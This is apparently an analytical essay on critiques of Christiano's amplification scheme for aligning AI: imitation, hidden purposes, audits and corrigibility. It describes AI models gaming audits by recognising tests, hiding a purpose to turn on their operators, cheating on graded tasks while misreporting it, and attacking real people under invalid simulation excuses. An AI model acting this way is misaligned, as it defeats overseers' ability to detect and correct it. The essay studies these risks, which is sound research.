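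The failures that Shen and colleagues describe are closer to Zhu's YouTube teams than to the Chinese Room. A single agent could do each of their tasks alone, and in the consultancy cases the agent that saw the whole problem always reasoned about the ethics. The team members could have understood what was going wrong if they had seen the whole problem too. Testing Yudkowsky's harder case would require a task that no member could understand even when shown all of it, and another way to tell whether the group had done what its members would have wanted.

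## Whether an imperfect copy of a human stays aligned

Even if an amplified group is capable and well-meaning, a new model has to learn from it. Any errors in what the model learns carry over into the next group, and the one after that. Yudkowsky spends the longer part of his memo, *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, on this copying step.

### What an exact copy would take

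Yudkowsky considers exact imitation the most interesting idea in the proposal. An AI rewarded for people's approval may find ways to earn that reward that those people would hate. An exact copy of a good person would do only what that person would do, so it would be just as trustworthy. He says he would trust Christiano with the keys to the universe, expecting to get them back later.

He objects that copying someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. A program can beat Shuusaku, a celebrated nineteenth-century Go player, just by finding strong moves, but to imitate him so well that a scholar couldn't tell the difference, it has to find the moves he would play, including the weak ones. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because that takes all of the calculator's abilities on top of the person's own.

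An AI that could copy a human exactly would need to be able to represent something equivalent to a whole human brain, and Yudkowsky sees no way for it to be less than a superintelligence. Other developers could therefore build dangerous AI well before anyone could build an exact copier. The scheme would also be circular, because its developers would need an extremely powerful, unaligned AI to start a process meant to produce aligned AI.

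Copying less impressive people does not help much. Yudkowsky's example is people with an IQ of 90 who think for one day. The copies would have to be generally intelligent and stay good even as members of an enormous and very strange bureaucracy. He thinks an AI able to produce them could reason about whole systems like those people and slip "all kinds of shenanigans" past its developers. In later rounds, the AI would also have to imitate amplified groups.

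The calculator example depends on the copy being exact, though. Most people can estimate in their heads that 48 times 21 is about 1,000, even though they can't reproduce everything a calculator does. How powerful the copier must be therefore depends on how accurate a copy the scheme needs.

### How loose the copy can be

Yudkowsky's answer depends on the kind of error. He would consider an AI pretty safe if it behaved exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points and the developers knew for certain that this was the only difference. But if its outputs were only close to Christiano's by some numerical measure, he expects that a clever adversary could do harm within the permitted difference. For example, changing one character in a computer program can be enough to cause harm.

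A copy might also pass the Turing test, meaning that a person who questions it can't tell it from a human. Yudkowsky thinks passing gives no protection against harms that a person can't detect. He worries about an output that does its job but also serves a hidden purpose, which he calls the X-and-only-X problem.

He uses D for the amount of imperfection the scheme allows. A "D-imitation" is a copy of a person with that much imperfection, and a "DD-imitation" is an equally imperfect copy of a group of D-imitations. The scheme would interest him in practice only if both kept the goodness of the original people.

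Christiano agrees that perfect imitation would solve the problem of hidden purposes, but he finds such imitation implausible and says his approach does not rely on it. His copies can make many mistakes as long as they do no harmful optimization, so a copy could be much less intelligent than the original without being misaligned. To prevent harmful optimization, he relies on informed oversight, which would give the overseer insight into the AI's reasoning, and on methods for finding situations in which a model would behave badly. If someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

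This answer has merit, because an imperfect copy of a kind person may well be harmless. But it gives up the advantage that drew Yudkowsky to the idea, which is that an exact copy's likeness to the person guarantees good behaviour. An imperfect copy has to be safe for some other reason, and someone has to check that it is.

### Weeding out dishonest predictors

In conversation, Christiano had described another way of getting faithful copies from untrusted AIs. As Yudkowsky understood it, the developers would train a million predictors of human behaviour, varied enough that at least one had faithful prediction as its only goal. Whenever the predictors disagreed enough, the developers would pause and have a real person do the task. They would eventually discard the predictors that kept doing worse. A dishonest predictor could behave perfectly for a long time, but as soon as it cheated, it would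 disagree with the honest one and trigger a check.

Yudkowsky estimates how many checks this would take. He supposes that a large group sends a quadrillion messages and that tampering with a billion of them could corrupt its output. A cheating predictor then needs to insert a fake only once in a million messages. Predictors give probabilities, because nobody can foresee exactly what a person will write. To produce a fake one time in a million, the cheating predictor must take a millionth of its probability away from the messages a person might really send. Each check against a real person therefore counts against it by a factor of only 0.999999.

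| Checks against a real person | Evidence against one cheat |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000001 to 1 |
| 1 million | 2.7 to 1 |
| 7 million | about 1,100 to 1 |
| 14 million | about 1.2 million to 1 |

Seven million checks give odds of 1,000 to 1 against a single cheat. But with a million predictors, some cheats will be lucky. If each predictor bets everything on its own guess about ten coin flips, roughly a thousand will guess all ten correctly and gain an advantage of about 1,000 to 1 over an honest predictor that doesn't gamble. Overcoming that advantage takes another seven million checks. Each check requires a person to think for a day, so the total is 14 million days of human work, or about 38,000 years.

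The arithmetic is right, though the starting numbers are only illustrative. Yudkowsky suspects that the developers would need 14 million checks for *each* bad predictor. One possible reason is that the bad predictors could take turns cheating, so evidence against one would not count against the next. If almost all of the million predictors were bad, the checks would take 14 trillion days of work, or about five years for everyone alive in 2018.

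The people doing this work would also have to be smart and trustworthy. Yudkowsky thinks clearing even 100 people for such a role would be a huge task.

He also doubts that anyone could compare the predictors. The only method he can see requires each predictor's full table of probabilities for everything a person might write. With only 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible messages of 100 characters, so no physical computer could store the table. He says he may be missing a mathematical trick, and in an added note he says he may have found a method that needs fewer samples, though he expects it to fail for imperfect copies.

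A project that trains a million predictors where a rival trains one could be a million times less efficient. Yudkowsky could accept a project about 20 times less efficient, but Christiano thinks that even one 10 times less efficient is almost totally doomed.

Christiano disputes the number of checks. His best guess is that, under plausible assumptions, the developers would need only O(1) samples per bad predictor. This means the number would stay below a fixed limit, which could be 3 or 3,000, even as the fakes became rarer. In Yudkowsky's calculation, the number keeps rising. Christiano gives no derivation in his reply. He describes this as a tricky maths problem, but not a very scary one compared with the others he faces.

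By then he had become pessimistic about large ensembles anyway. He had suggested them as one of three techniques when Yudkowsky asked how anyone could solve the problem, and had not meant them as a necessary part of the scheme. In a comment on *Prize for probable problems*, he says that a construction by the researcher Jessica Taylor and discussions with people at MIRI persuaded him that getting an honest predictor takes a fairly large number of extra bits of information. Each extra bit doubles the number of candidates, so a million predictors cover about 20 bits, and 40 bits would require about a trillion. Even with very few checks per bad predictor, the total number of checks would then be enormous.

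Yudkowsky's most detailed calculation is therefore about a method that Christiano had already abandoned, partly because of arguments from MIRI. It does not apply to the methods Christiano preferred by the time he replied. He was hopeful about verification (proving that a model cannot behave in certain ways) and transparency (making its internal workings understandable).

### Did Cotra's explainer shape Yudkowsky's target?

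If Christiano did not rely on perfect imitation, Yudkowsky may have given it so much space because of Cotra's explainer, which the memo names as one of its two targets. The opening lines on MIRI's blog give only the explainer's title, but there is little doubt that Yudkowsky meant Cotra's post, since it was already public and she introduces that phrase in it as her own name for the scheme.

In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Cotra puts imitation first among the narrow methods and says it is generally the least risky. She defines it as training an AI to mimic an expert exactly. One way to do this, she suggests, is to train the AI to produce actions that a second model can't tell from the expert's.

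Yudkowsky's point about the Turing test counts against this suggestion, because a copy that fools a judge may still have any fault the judge cannot see. He discusses the same arrangement as a generative adversarial network (GAN), where one network produces imitations and another tries to detect them. As far as he can tell, the detector must be at least as smart as the imitator, and the developers must have some reason to trust the detector. Cotra does not say where a trustworthy detector would come from.

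Her first condition for success also suggests a close copy, since the new AI must behave as H would have and lose nothing important that H values. Vladimir Slepnev, a reader of Zhu's FAQ, took this literally and told Christiano that even the first round would then need technology close to uploading a human mind into a computer. A trusted team of fast uploads could stop other AIs from arising and work out what to do next, so the later rounds would hardly matter.

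Christiano answered that the first assistant did not have to be at human level. He expected it to be better than people in some respects and worse in others, like existing AI. It would try to help H get what H wants, but would not contain most of H's values. He agreed that Cotra's wording of the condition was problematic and said he would probably correct it.

The commenter who called Cotra's assumption of a nearly human-level A[0] misleading cited this exchange. That assumption and the wording of the first condition both remain in the republished post.

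Christiano's admission covered only the first condition. He thought the descriptions in the body of the post, where the assumption about A[0] appears, were mostly fine. But he had just told Slepnev that the first assistant did not need to be human-level, so the commenter's complaint about A[0] is reasonable.

The memo gives only limited support for the idea that Cotra led Yudkowsky to attack the wrong proposal. Several of his assumptions, including the one-day limit and the million predictors, are absent from her post, and he says he got them from Christiano. His assumption that the agents are duller than the average person conflicts with her nearly human-level assistant. He also says that some of Christiano's remarks sounded as if Christiano was not advocating perfect imitation, which is why he also discusses imperfect copies. At most, Cotra's post may have encouraged him to treat imitation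 as the centre of the scheme.

The explainer's influence is easier to see in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a separate critique. Its author says they understand Christiano's method mainly from one post, and uses Cotra's notation of H, A[0] and Amplify(H, A[0]). A critic who relies on the explainer this way would inherit any mistake in it.

### Zhu moves the weight to reinforcement learning

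In question 1.2.3 of the FAQ, Zhu's sceptic worries that imitation would lose many small details. The resulting AI might be "mostly aligned", which could be tolerable after one round but not after a hundred. If each round kept 99% of what mattered and the losses compounded, about 37% would remain after a hundred rounds.

Zhu accepts the point and replies that imitation mainly gives the new agent a starting point, while most of the assurance of alignment comes from semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In this step, the amplified group helps decide the new agent's rewards and trains it to answer questions about its own reasoning. The developers also train it to behave well in difficult situations, for instance by having "red teams" invent scenarios that tempt it to misbehave.

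Zhu adds that many people wrongly believe Christiano's agenda is only to run an aligned assistant for longer, imitate the result, and repeat, much as AlphaGo Zero does. This explains how the assistant gains ability but leaves out the parts that are supposed to keep it aligned, such as inspecting its reasoning.

This correction is useful and agrees with what Christiano told Yudkowsky. Zhu does not mention that the misconception closely resembles the core idea in Cotra's post, which the FAQ recommends as an introduction. Although Cotra allows for training by reward, she never mentions inspecting the AI's reasoning, so a reader who followed Zhu's recommendation could come away with the misconception Zhu wanted to correct.

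Zhu's sceptic also has a milder worry than Yudkowsky's. Copying loses details by accident, and accidental errors in different copies may partly cancel out. Yudkowsky worries that a powerful AI doing the copying might choose its errors. It could be right about nearly everything and wrong only where it would do the most damage, so high average accuracy would not be reassuring.

Zhu presents reinforcement learning as the solution, but Yudkowsky valued imitation because it could avoid the dangers of reinforcement learning. Someone who knew only the FAQ would think that Zhu had removed a weakness from the scheme. Zhu doesn't mention that, from Yudkowsky's perspective, this answer confirms that the scheme lacks the protection he found most promising and must depend on oversight instead.

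Elsewhere in the FAQ, Zhu gives a partial answer to the argument about Shuusaku. Each new agent is supposed to be stronger than the previous one but much weaker than the amplified group that trains it. Yudkowsky's argument implies that an exact copier would have to be at least as capable as the group. If a rough copy is good enough, the new agent can be weaker than the group. Zhu uses this difference in strength to explain why the agent could not easily manipulate the group, but does not connect it to the difficulty of imitation.

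### Shah's third and fourth points

Shah covers imitation in the third of his four points about the memo. He reports that exact imitation would avoid the problems of reinforcement learning but is harder to achieve than superintelligence, and that any imperfection very quickly brings the problems back. According to Shah, Christiano replies that he is not aiming for exact imitation and that he relies on a strong overseer and on techniques for improving worst-case performance.

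Shah gives the best of the three explainers' accounts of the objection, because he keeps the conclusion and most of the reasoning. But he makes Yudkowsky sound more absolute than he was. Yudkowsky thought that a slightly duller copy of Christiano could be safe, and that safety depended on the kind of imperfection. Shah's newsletter leaves this out, along with the fact that nobody had shown how to make a copy that was inexact in a safe way. It also omits the problem of timing.

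Shah's fourth point, about ensembles, is that some of the large unaligned neural networks Christiano wants to use to imitate humans may act as adversaries, and that finding these would take millions of samples per unaligned agent. Shah reports this accurately, and he is also right that Christiano was no longer optimistic about ensembles and could see ways to reduce the number of samples. But he leaves out that each sample is a day of a person's thought. Machine-learning researchers regularly train on millions of examples, so without that detail readers may not see why millions would be too many.

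Shah also leaves out the impossible tables of probabilities and the need for millions of trustworthy people. He doesn't mention that MIRI helped change Christiano's mind, although this is clearer in the prize thread than in the memo. As a result, Christiano appears in his account to have moved on from the idea by himself.

The objection about imitation is one of the two that worry Shah most. He is somewhat optimistic about informed oversight if researchers have strong tools for interpreting neural networks, but much less optimistic if they also need verification, which he thinks is unlikely to scale far enough. Verification was one of the approaches Christiano had become more optimistic about.

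### Neutral learners and squiggles

In July 2018, Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a long comment under Zhu's FAQ. He complained that Christiano often reasons as if training an AI to do X produces an AI that does X. Zhu reasons the same way in answering question 1.2.3, trusting the new agent to be aligned because the developers train it as they trained the first one, by rewarding what they approve of and punishing subversive thoughts.

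Yudkowsky expects training to produce a system that mostly does what it was trained to do but has "weird squiggles". These are inputs that look ordinary but make the system behave in ways its developers did not intend. For example, a change to a photograph that is too small for a person to notice can make an image recognition network mislabel it. He does not think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove such errors. A system that acts powerfully in the world will run into them often, because its own actions lead to unusual situations. If a squiggle grew large enough, it could become a part of the AI with its own goals.

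Yudkowsky also questions whether the learner itself would be neutral. Gradient descent, the ordinary step-by-step training method, is neutral because it has no aims. But he thinks any process powerful enough to reproduce human thought faithfully from labelled examples is too powerful for anyone to assume it is neutral.

He anticipates the reply that a weaker, neutral AI could train the stronger one, and so on back to gradient descent. He argues that a neutral process can still produce an AI full of squiggles, and that this AI will not be neutral when it trains the next one. He adds that a person with an IQ of 100 could not build an aligned person with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years. He therefore thinks the first AI in the chain must already be very smart and dangerous, and that gradient descent is too crude to align it.

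Christiano said that in practice he nearly always meant training by gradient descent, and he agreed that the resulting AI has to work. He treated most squiggles as an ordinary problem of unfamiliar data. When the system performs badly on some inputs, developers can train it on them and repeat. He thought the evidence so far suggested that retraining limits the total harm from mistakes, even as the inputs change.

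He considers rare catastrophic failures a harder problem. A mistake in one email out of a billion does little harm, but if the one mistake is to disable retraining, retraining cannot fix it. He therefore wants a model that never fails irrecoverably, even in the lab. It would not need to match human judgment in every detail, because it could stay very far from anything irreversible. He hopes that keeping this distance makes the task only slightly harder, and that developers can recognise a model that would fail to keep it in some situation. He felt that Yudkowsky had not engaged with this hope.

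A similar exchange about evolution took place in the comments on the LessWrong copy of the memo, *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Yudkowsky's analogy is that natural selection rewarded only the spread of genes but produced humans, who want hundreds of other things. Christiano replied that developers, unlike evolution, could deliberately try to prevent this. They could train the AI on cases where the intended goal and its likely substitutes call for different actions. They could also keep the overseer nearly as smart as the AI throughout training. Using such an overseer may help in later rounds, but it doesn't fully answer the worry that the first AI is already dangerous, because the overseer at that stage is an unaided human.

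Another commenter under the FAQ doubted that developers could separate avoiding catastrophe from the rest of the AI's work. If the AI is helping to prevent a nuclear war, many small decisions that err in the same direction could together cause the catastrophe. A vote among several copies would not catch these errors if all the copies shared the same flaw.

Christiano offered one testable claim. His best guess was that a large enough network with enough data would resist deliberately altered images if it was trained on such images. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

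## Whether an overseer can detect a hidden purpose

An imperfect copy of a well-meaning person is safe only if someone can tell when it has picked up aims the person never had. Yudkowsky thinks detecting such aims is much harder than checking that the copy does its job.

### A program with a second purpose

Suppose a developer asks an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. The developer can run the program on scrambled cubes and reward the AI for solutions with fewer moves. If the program also varies its use of the computer's memory so that the hardware gives off mobile phone signals, it still passes every test because it still solves every cube.

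In this example from the memo, X is solving the cube and Y is sending the signals. Yudkowsky calls the difficulty "X-and-only-X". A developer can write a test for X and train an AI on it. But the developer wants a program that the AI optimised only for X. No simple test measures that, because Y could be any number of things, many of them subtle.

This lets careless developers move faster. A team that ignores hidden purposes can plug in its test for X and let the training run, while a careful team first has to solve new and basic research problems. Yudkowsky doesn't call these problems unsolvable, but he finds it extremely plausible that the whole class of added difficulties that includes X-and-only-X would add two years to development, by which time the careless team might have finished.

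Christiano describes the problem slightly differently. He says that training selects an AI only for X but is liable to produce an agent that pursues Y, and that agent's actions then serve both X and Y. On this description, the hidden purpose comes from the agent itself, even though nobody rewarded Y.

### Christiano's two steps

An exact copy of a person would avoid the problem, but Christiano doesn't expect to have one. He relies instead on two unfinished lines of research.

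He calls the first "informed oversight". If an agent chooses an action partly for the sake of Y, the overseer should be able to recognize that the action has this side effect. Christiano wants an overseer that is smarter than the agent and has some insight into its thinking. The agent could, for instance, share part of its neural network with a second AI that generates explanations, so the explanations draw on the same internal information as the actions. In the cube example, the overseer would have to notice that the odd pattern of memory use does not help solve the cube.

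The second line covers situations the overseer hasn't seen. An agent might behave well throughout training and do something terrible in one rare case. Christiano wants techniques that find the situations where an agent is most likely to do harm, prove that it won't do harm, or make its internal workings clear enough for people to see why it won't.

Both steps depend on amplification to produce the smarter overseer, so the answer is open to the earlier doubts about whether a group of helpers is more capable than its members and still shares their goals. Christiano thought both steps were hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either.

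### What survives in the explainers

None of the three explainers uses the name X-and-only-X. Cotra, who wrote before the memo, says in her first condition that distillation should work "without introducing any misaligned optimization", which covers the phone signals in principle. But she gives no reason to think that such optimization would be hard to notice. In her opening pages she describes the danger of developers specifying the goal slightly wrong, whereas in Yudkowsky's example they specify the cube perfectly and still get the signals.

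Shah shortens the problem further, to a remark that imperfect imitation brings back "the problems of RL" (reinforcement learning). Researchers who subscribed to the newsletter would have known several such problems, but probably not this one under this name, since Yudkowsky said in the memo that he had not yet written it up. Shah names both halves of Christiano's answer, so his readers learn what Christiano proposes, but not about the cube program that makes it necessary.

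Zhu comes closest in question 1.1.2 of *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, where the sceptic asks whether training on approval only teaches an AI to *appear* to do what its operator wants. Zhu answers that developers also train the AI to explain its actions in as much detail as anyone asks for. They pick some of these explanations at random, evaluate them thoroughly, and punish the AI severely if any of its reasons look subversive. Zhu compares this to a meticulous boss who grills an employee about a report.

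The sceptic then asks why the explanations should match the AI's real thinking. Zhu admits that nothing guarantees this but expects honesty to be the easiest way to earn reward. If an employee lies about how he reached a conclusion, or a company lies about its spending, checking the story will reveal inconsistencies.

A financial auditor, however, can compare the company's story with bank statements and suppliers' invoices, which the company did not write. An overseer needs a similar independent record of how the AI reached its answer. For some work, that record exists. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a recent example involving Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic. An automatic grader had marked some of the model's solutions to programming tasks as cheating. On a first skim, peralice found the model's own account so convincing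 that the grader seemed to be at fault. A closer look showed that the numbers in that account differed slightly from those in the model's code, and that the difference materially affected what the code did.

This supports Zhu's view that lies leave traces and his insistence that audits be thorough. But the evidence was in the code, which anyone could read. If the lie had been about why the model chose those numbers, peralice could only have checked it against the network's internals.

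In a related objection, a reader of the FAQ asked how people can judge whether an AI's explanation is correct if they can't understand what the AI is doing without it. The reader suggested that the answer might be that checking a solution is easier than finding one. This helps with X, since checking that a cube is solved is far easier than solving it, but it helps less with "and only X", because the checker has no particular thing to look for.

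In question 1.1.5, the sceptic raises Yudkowsky's problem almost directly, asking whether the AI could learn to give justifications that seem innocent but are harmful. Zhu replies that people should not expect this, because "by assumption" they evaluate the justifications thoroughly enough to catch any subversive thinking. But Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can evaluate them that thoroughly.

The rest of Zhu's answer is about another danger, that an AI with no bad intentions might lead its operator to a terrible conclusion by steps the operator approves of at the time. Zhu calls this potentially severe but not fatal to the agenda, partly because a very clever human assistant could do the same. The assumption in the answer's first sentence has already excluded hidden purposes, though a reader could easily take this passage for a frank discussion of them.

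Two questions earlier, though, Zhu says that getting comprehensible descriptions of arbitrary thinking is a major open problem, and the one Christiano was working on most. The assumption is therefore a placeholder for research still to be done, but Zhu doesn't explicitly connect the two answers.

### The arithmetic of audits

The sceptic worries that the more powerful agents in later rounds could manipulate their overseers. Zhu replies that the amplified group is stronger than the agent it trains and can recognise any subversive plan. Thorough evaluations take a lot of resources, and the group carries them out only rarely and at random, but the punishment for failing one is extreme. Zhu compares this to a government that tortures and murders the families of the tax evaders it catches, so that even someone 99% sure of getting away with it wouldn't evade tax.

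Audits deter cheating only if the agent would lose by it on average. This requires pL to be greater than (1 − p)G, where p is the chance of an audit, L is the penalty when an audit catches the agent, and G is what the agent gains each time it cheats without being caught. If the group audits 1% of answers, the penalty has to be more than 99 times the gain.

That calculation assumes that the agent can't tell when it is being audited. Suppose it can recognise 90% of audits and behaves well during those. Out of 100,000 answers, the group audits 1,000. The agent spots 900 of these audits, cheats in the other 100 and is penalised 100 times. It also cheats successfully in the 99,000 answers that nobody audits. The penalty now has to exceed 990 times the gain.

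An audit can also miss the cheating it is looking for:

| With 1% of answers audited | Penalty needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| Agent recognises no audits, and audits catch all cheating | more than 99 times the gain |
| Agent recognises 90% of audits, and the rest catch all cheating | more than 990 times the gain |
| Agent recognises no audits, and each catches cheating one time in ten | more than 999 times the gain |
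| Agent recognises 90% of audits, and each of the rest catches cheating one time in ten | more than about 9,900 times the gain |
| Audits never catch this kind of cheating | no penalty is enough |

The last row covers the X-and-only-X problem. In Zhu's analogy, the tax evader fears the auditor because the auditor knows what evasion looks like. Harsher punishment can make up for rare audits, but it has no effect if the overseer cannot see the hidden purpose, Y.

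Developers can write a penalty of any size into a reward function, but a penalty that an AI has never received may not deter it. Training changes the AI's behaviour in response to the rewards and penalties it gets, and in the second row only about one cheat in a thousand leads to a penalty. The gain from cheating may also have no natural upper limit. Unlike a tax evader, who can't abolish the tax office, an AI that successfully attacked the oversight system could escape later audits.

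Zhu's scheme works better against habitual cheating. At an audit rate of 1%, an agent that cheats 100 times has about a 63% chance of being caught in at least one audit, and a single discovery would alert the developers to the rest. If the agent avoids nine audits in ten, the chance of discovery falls to about 10%. Whether or not it can avoid audits, an agent that waits to cheat once, when the stakes are highest, is harder to deter.

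The group could also choose which answers to audit *after* the agent has produced them. The agent would then have no audit to recognise, and the threshold would stay at 99. This is possible for ordinary work such as a report or a program, but not for the situations that matter most to Christiano's second step, because nobody can safely give an AI a real opportunity to seize power and inspect its choice afterwards. Developers have to stage those situations, and the agent may notice that they are staged.

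### Agents that look out for tests

A participant in the discussion under the FAQ described an agent that would devote 99% of its thinking to doing exactly what a helpful and correctable AI would do, and a well-hidden 1% to working out whether it was still in a test and whether to turn on its operators. The participant argued that overseers would need a complete understanding of the agent's thinking to spot that 1%, and that the transparency tools of the time could not provide it.

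Christiano agreed that his worst-case techniques have to meet this threat, but he denied that doing so requires complete understanding. An adversary searching for bad behaviour can have advantages that are absent in real use. For example, it can probe the model from inside, or have an easier task, such as finding any input that makes the model think something remotely suspicious. The search succeeds if it is much more likely to expose a problem in training than the problem is to appear in use. He also hoped that interpretability tools could detect the thought "should I turn on them?" without explaining everything else in the network.

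The participant replied that adversarial training might stop the hidden 1% from doing anything dangerous without removing it, so it would still be looking for an opportunity. Christiano seemed willing to accept that if the opportunity was much more likely to come during training than afterwards. He said that how good the search has to be depends on how likely bad behaviour was to begin with.

In 2018 this was a thought experiment, but current models notice tests. The UK's AI Security Institute examines new models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

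An agent that often suspects a test can't necessarily tell audits from real use. Its suspicion weakens an audit only to the extent that it is more common in audits than elsewhere. Suppose an agent suspected an evaluation in 96% of tests. That figure shouldn't be used in the audit calculation as the share of audits recognised, because it doesn't show how often the agent would suspect a test in real use. If the agent suspects a test 96% of the time whether or not there is one, and behaves well whenever it does, it cheats in 40 of the 1,000 audited answers and in 3,960 of the 99,000 others. The penalty needed is then back to 99 times the gain, and the agent also behaves well 96% of the time.

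Models can be badly wrong about whether their actions affect real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the security test it was taking. In simulated replays, the model frequently gave invalid justifications for thinking that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

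Here belief in a test was associated with worse behaviour, the opposite of the problem raised in the audit argument. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their finding also counts against relying on a model's explanations, since a model that gives invalid reasons for its actions is harder to monitor whether or not it intends to deceive.

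Some evidence also points in the feared direction. Peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task that it could pass by cheating, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. If audits were signalled as clearly as the benchmark was in that sentence, the penalty needed to deter Fable 5.2 would be about 480 times the gain, against about 106 times for Fable 5.1. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, picked the comparison that had looked most telling in earlier experiments, and calls the results very tentative. Telling a model about a test is also different from the model working it out for itself.

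Anthropic has begun to look for suspicion of being tested inside the model as well as in its writing. In its audits, an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores how strongly the model's internal state represents the situation as a test and affects a real choice as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for the newer Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

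This is closer to the informed oversight that Christiano described than reading a model's explanations would be. If the readings are right, the tools can detect a thought about being tested that the model never expressed, which is encouraging for his hope of finding one dangerous thought without understanding the whole network. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Awareness of a test damages the audit only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that awareness of evaluations may be more widespread than the company believes.

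### Wei Dai's third guarantee

Even an overseer that can inspect one agent well has to pass this ability on. Wei Dai, who had won the largest listed award in Christiano's prize contest, raised this point in the same discussion. Christiano argues by induction that if the system is safe at one round, it can train a safe successor for the next. He wanted two guarantees to hold at every round. The performance guarantee is that the system does well on average, and the control guarantee is that it never deliberately works against its operator on any input.

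Dai pointed out that these two guarantees are not enough to get from one round to the next. During distillation, the amplified group has to notice any harmful optimization in the new agent. A group that performs well on average can still miss obscure kinds, and the control guarantee ensures only that the group has no harmful aims of its own. Dai therefore proposed a third guarantee, that the group can detect any violation of the control guarantee in the agents it will have to inspect. The group must also detect any agent that lacks this ability to inspect, because otherwise the guarantees would fail a round later.

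In the FAQ, Zhu asserts something very like this guarantee without naming it. He says the amplified group can recognise any subversive plan because it has enough power to evaluate all the thinking behind the plan. Dai argues that the two guarantees do not entail this.

Christiano thought that good average performance could be enough if developers set the task up properly. The group's task would be something like "find an input on which the new agent behaves badly", though he said that this literal request would not work and that finding a version that does was an important research goal. The group would attempt the task repeatedly. If it failed 10% of the time, 10% of the tests would miss a fault, which is very different from the agent behaving badly on 10% of its inputs. Ten independent tests would all miss the fault only once in ten billion times.

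Dai asked what would happen if the group was good at inspecting every possible agent except the current one. Its misses would then not be independent, so repetition would not help. Christiano answered that about half of the group's training tasks would concern the current agent, so a group that failed on that agent would not be performing well on average.

Dai and Christiano then discussed "regret bounds", which limit the total amount by which a learner falls short of a good alternative over time. Dai observed that a learner well inside its bound could give 1,000 wrong answers in a row without exceeding it. Christiano agreed, and said that the developers would then need to run the test 1,001 times, which would probably still be a tiny part of the training.

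Christiano's reply also assumes that inspecting the agent is "not too hard", meaning that the training could produce a model that does the necessary subtasks well. He acknowledged that he would have to argue for this. If no one could train a system to certify that an agent is harmless, he wrote, the approach would fail anyway. Scoring also seems to be a difficulty, because Christiano's plan has the amplified group itself score the helpers' work. If the group can't detect a certain kind of fault, it may not mark its helpers down for missing it, and their average score could be high even though they still miss it.

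### Would a reliable inspector make the scheme unnecessary?

Yudkowsky had a more basic objection to inspecting an AI's thoughts. As he understood the plan, people or trained AIs would judge whether each small step of reasoning had properties that would add up to an intelligent, aligned and correctable whole. He thought this might be possible one day, but that it was the same problem as building an aligned AGI. Anyone who knew which steps to approve could build the AGI directly, without amplification.

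He also doubted that the important steps could all be put into words. Someone who can reason aloud about Go but can't get better by playing it lacks part of general intelligence. The inspector would therefore have to judge steps such as "develop an intuition for Go by playing Go", and it is far from obvious what a person would look for in such a step. Zhu's analogy of a boss questioning an employee does not address this problem, because an employee can explain only the reasoning he can put into words.

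Christiano agreed that if people could inspect steps in this way, they would have solved alignment. But he didn't think it followed that they could build a useful AI directly, because they might be able to tell which ways of thinking are safe without knowing which ones are effective. An AI built only from knowledge of what is safe could be hopelessly inefficient, and Christiano wanted one that could compete with unsafe AIs.

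He also thought Yudkowsky had misread the plan. The overseer would mostly judge the agent's actions and its behaviour in hypothetical situations, and would look inside it only to help make those judgments. He hoped that getting an explanation of how an AI's action would cause a catastrophe need not be much harder than the AI learning how to cause one. He expected Yudkowsky to doubt this and admitted that getting such an explanation involved several hard steps. The hardest was understanding the AI's complex model of the world well enough to show why a particular action would be catastrophic.

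## Whether willingness to be corrected is easy to learn

No overseer will catch every fault in an AI, so Christiano also wants the AI to be corrigible. A corrigible AI accepts correction and helps its operator stay in charge, including by reporting faults it finds in itself. His scheme depends heavily on how easily an AI can learn this disposition and whether the disposition survives many rounds of training.

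Zhu's FAQ discusses corrigibility, and Yudkowsky responded to it with an objection he had not made in his memo. The memo, Cotra's explainer and Shah's summary of the memo do not discuss corrigibility.

### Christiano's two intuitions

In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, the sceptic imagines an operator who delegates oversight to a well-meaning assistant, who delegates it to another, and so on. The hundredth assistant may have a badly distorted idea of what the operator cares about. Zhu agrees, and says this is why Christiano wants each round to pass on extreme caution as well as alignment. Each agent would be cautious about whether it is aligned and whether it is cautious enough, and would ask its overseer whenever it was unsure what the overseer would approve of. If the overseer's assistants were unsure too, they would ask the human.

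The sceptic then asks why corrigibility would not get distorted in the same way. Zhu answers with two strong intuitions of Christiano's:

- Corrigibility has a simple core that people should find easy to impart to a powerful AI.
- Corrigibility is robust, because agents that are somewhat corrigible want to become more so.

Earlier in the FAQ, the sceptic worries that human values are very hard for an AI to learn. In reply, Zhu quotes Christiano's remark that an AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that its user would not approve of being killed. An AI could be wrong about many details of what the user wants and still know that it should ask the user what to do and not manipulate them.

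Christiano argues for the second intuition in his essay *Corrigibility*, which *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes. An agent generally prefers to build other agents that share its preferences, so one with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences will probably pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent instead wants its successors to share the overseer's preferences. It knows these only roughly, but it knows the overseer would like the rough version to get better. Agents that start with quite different errors should therefore all improve. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, and compares the succession of AIs to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam.

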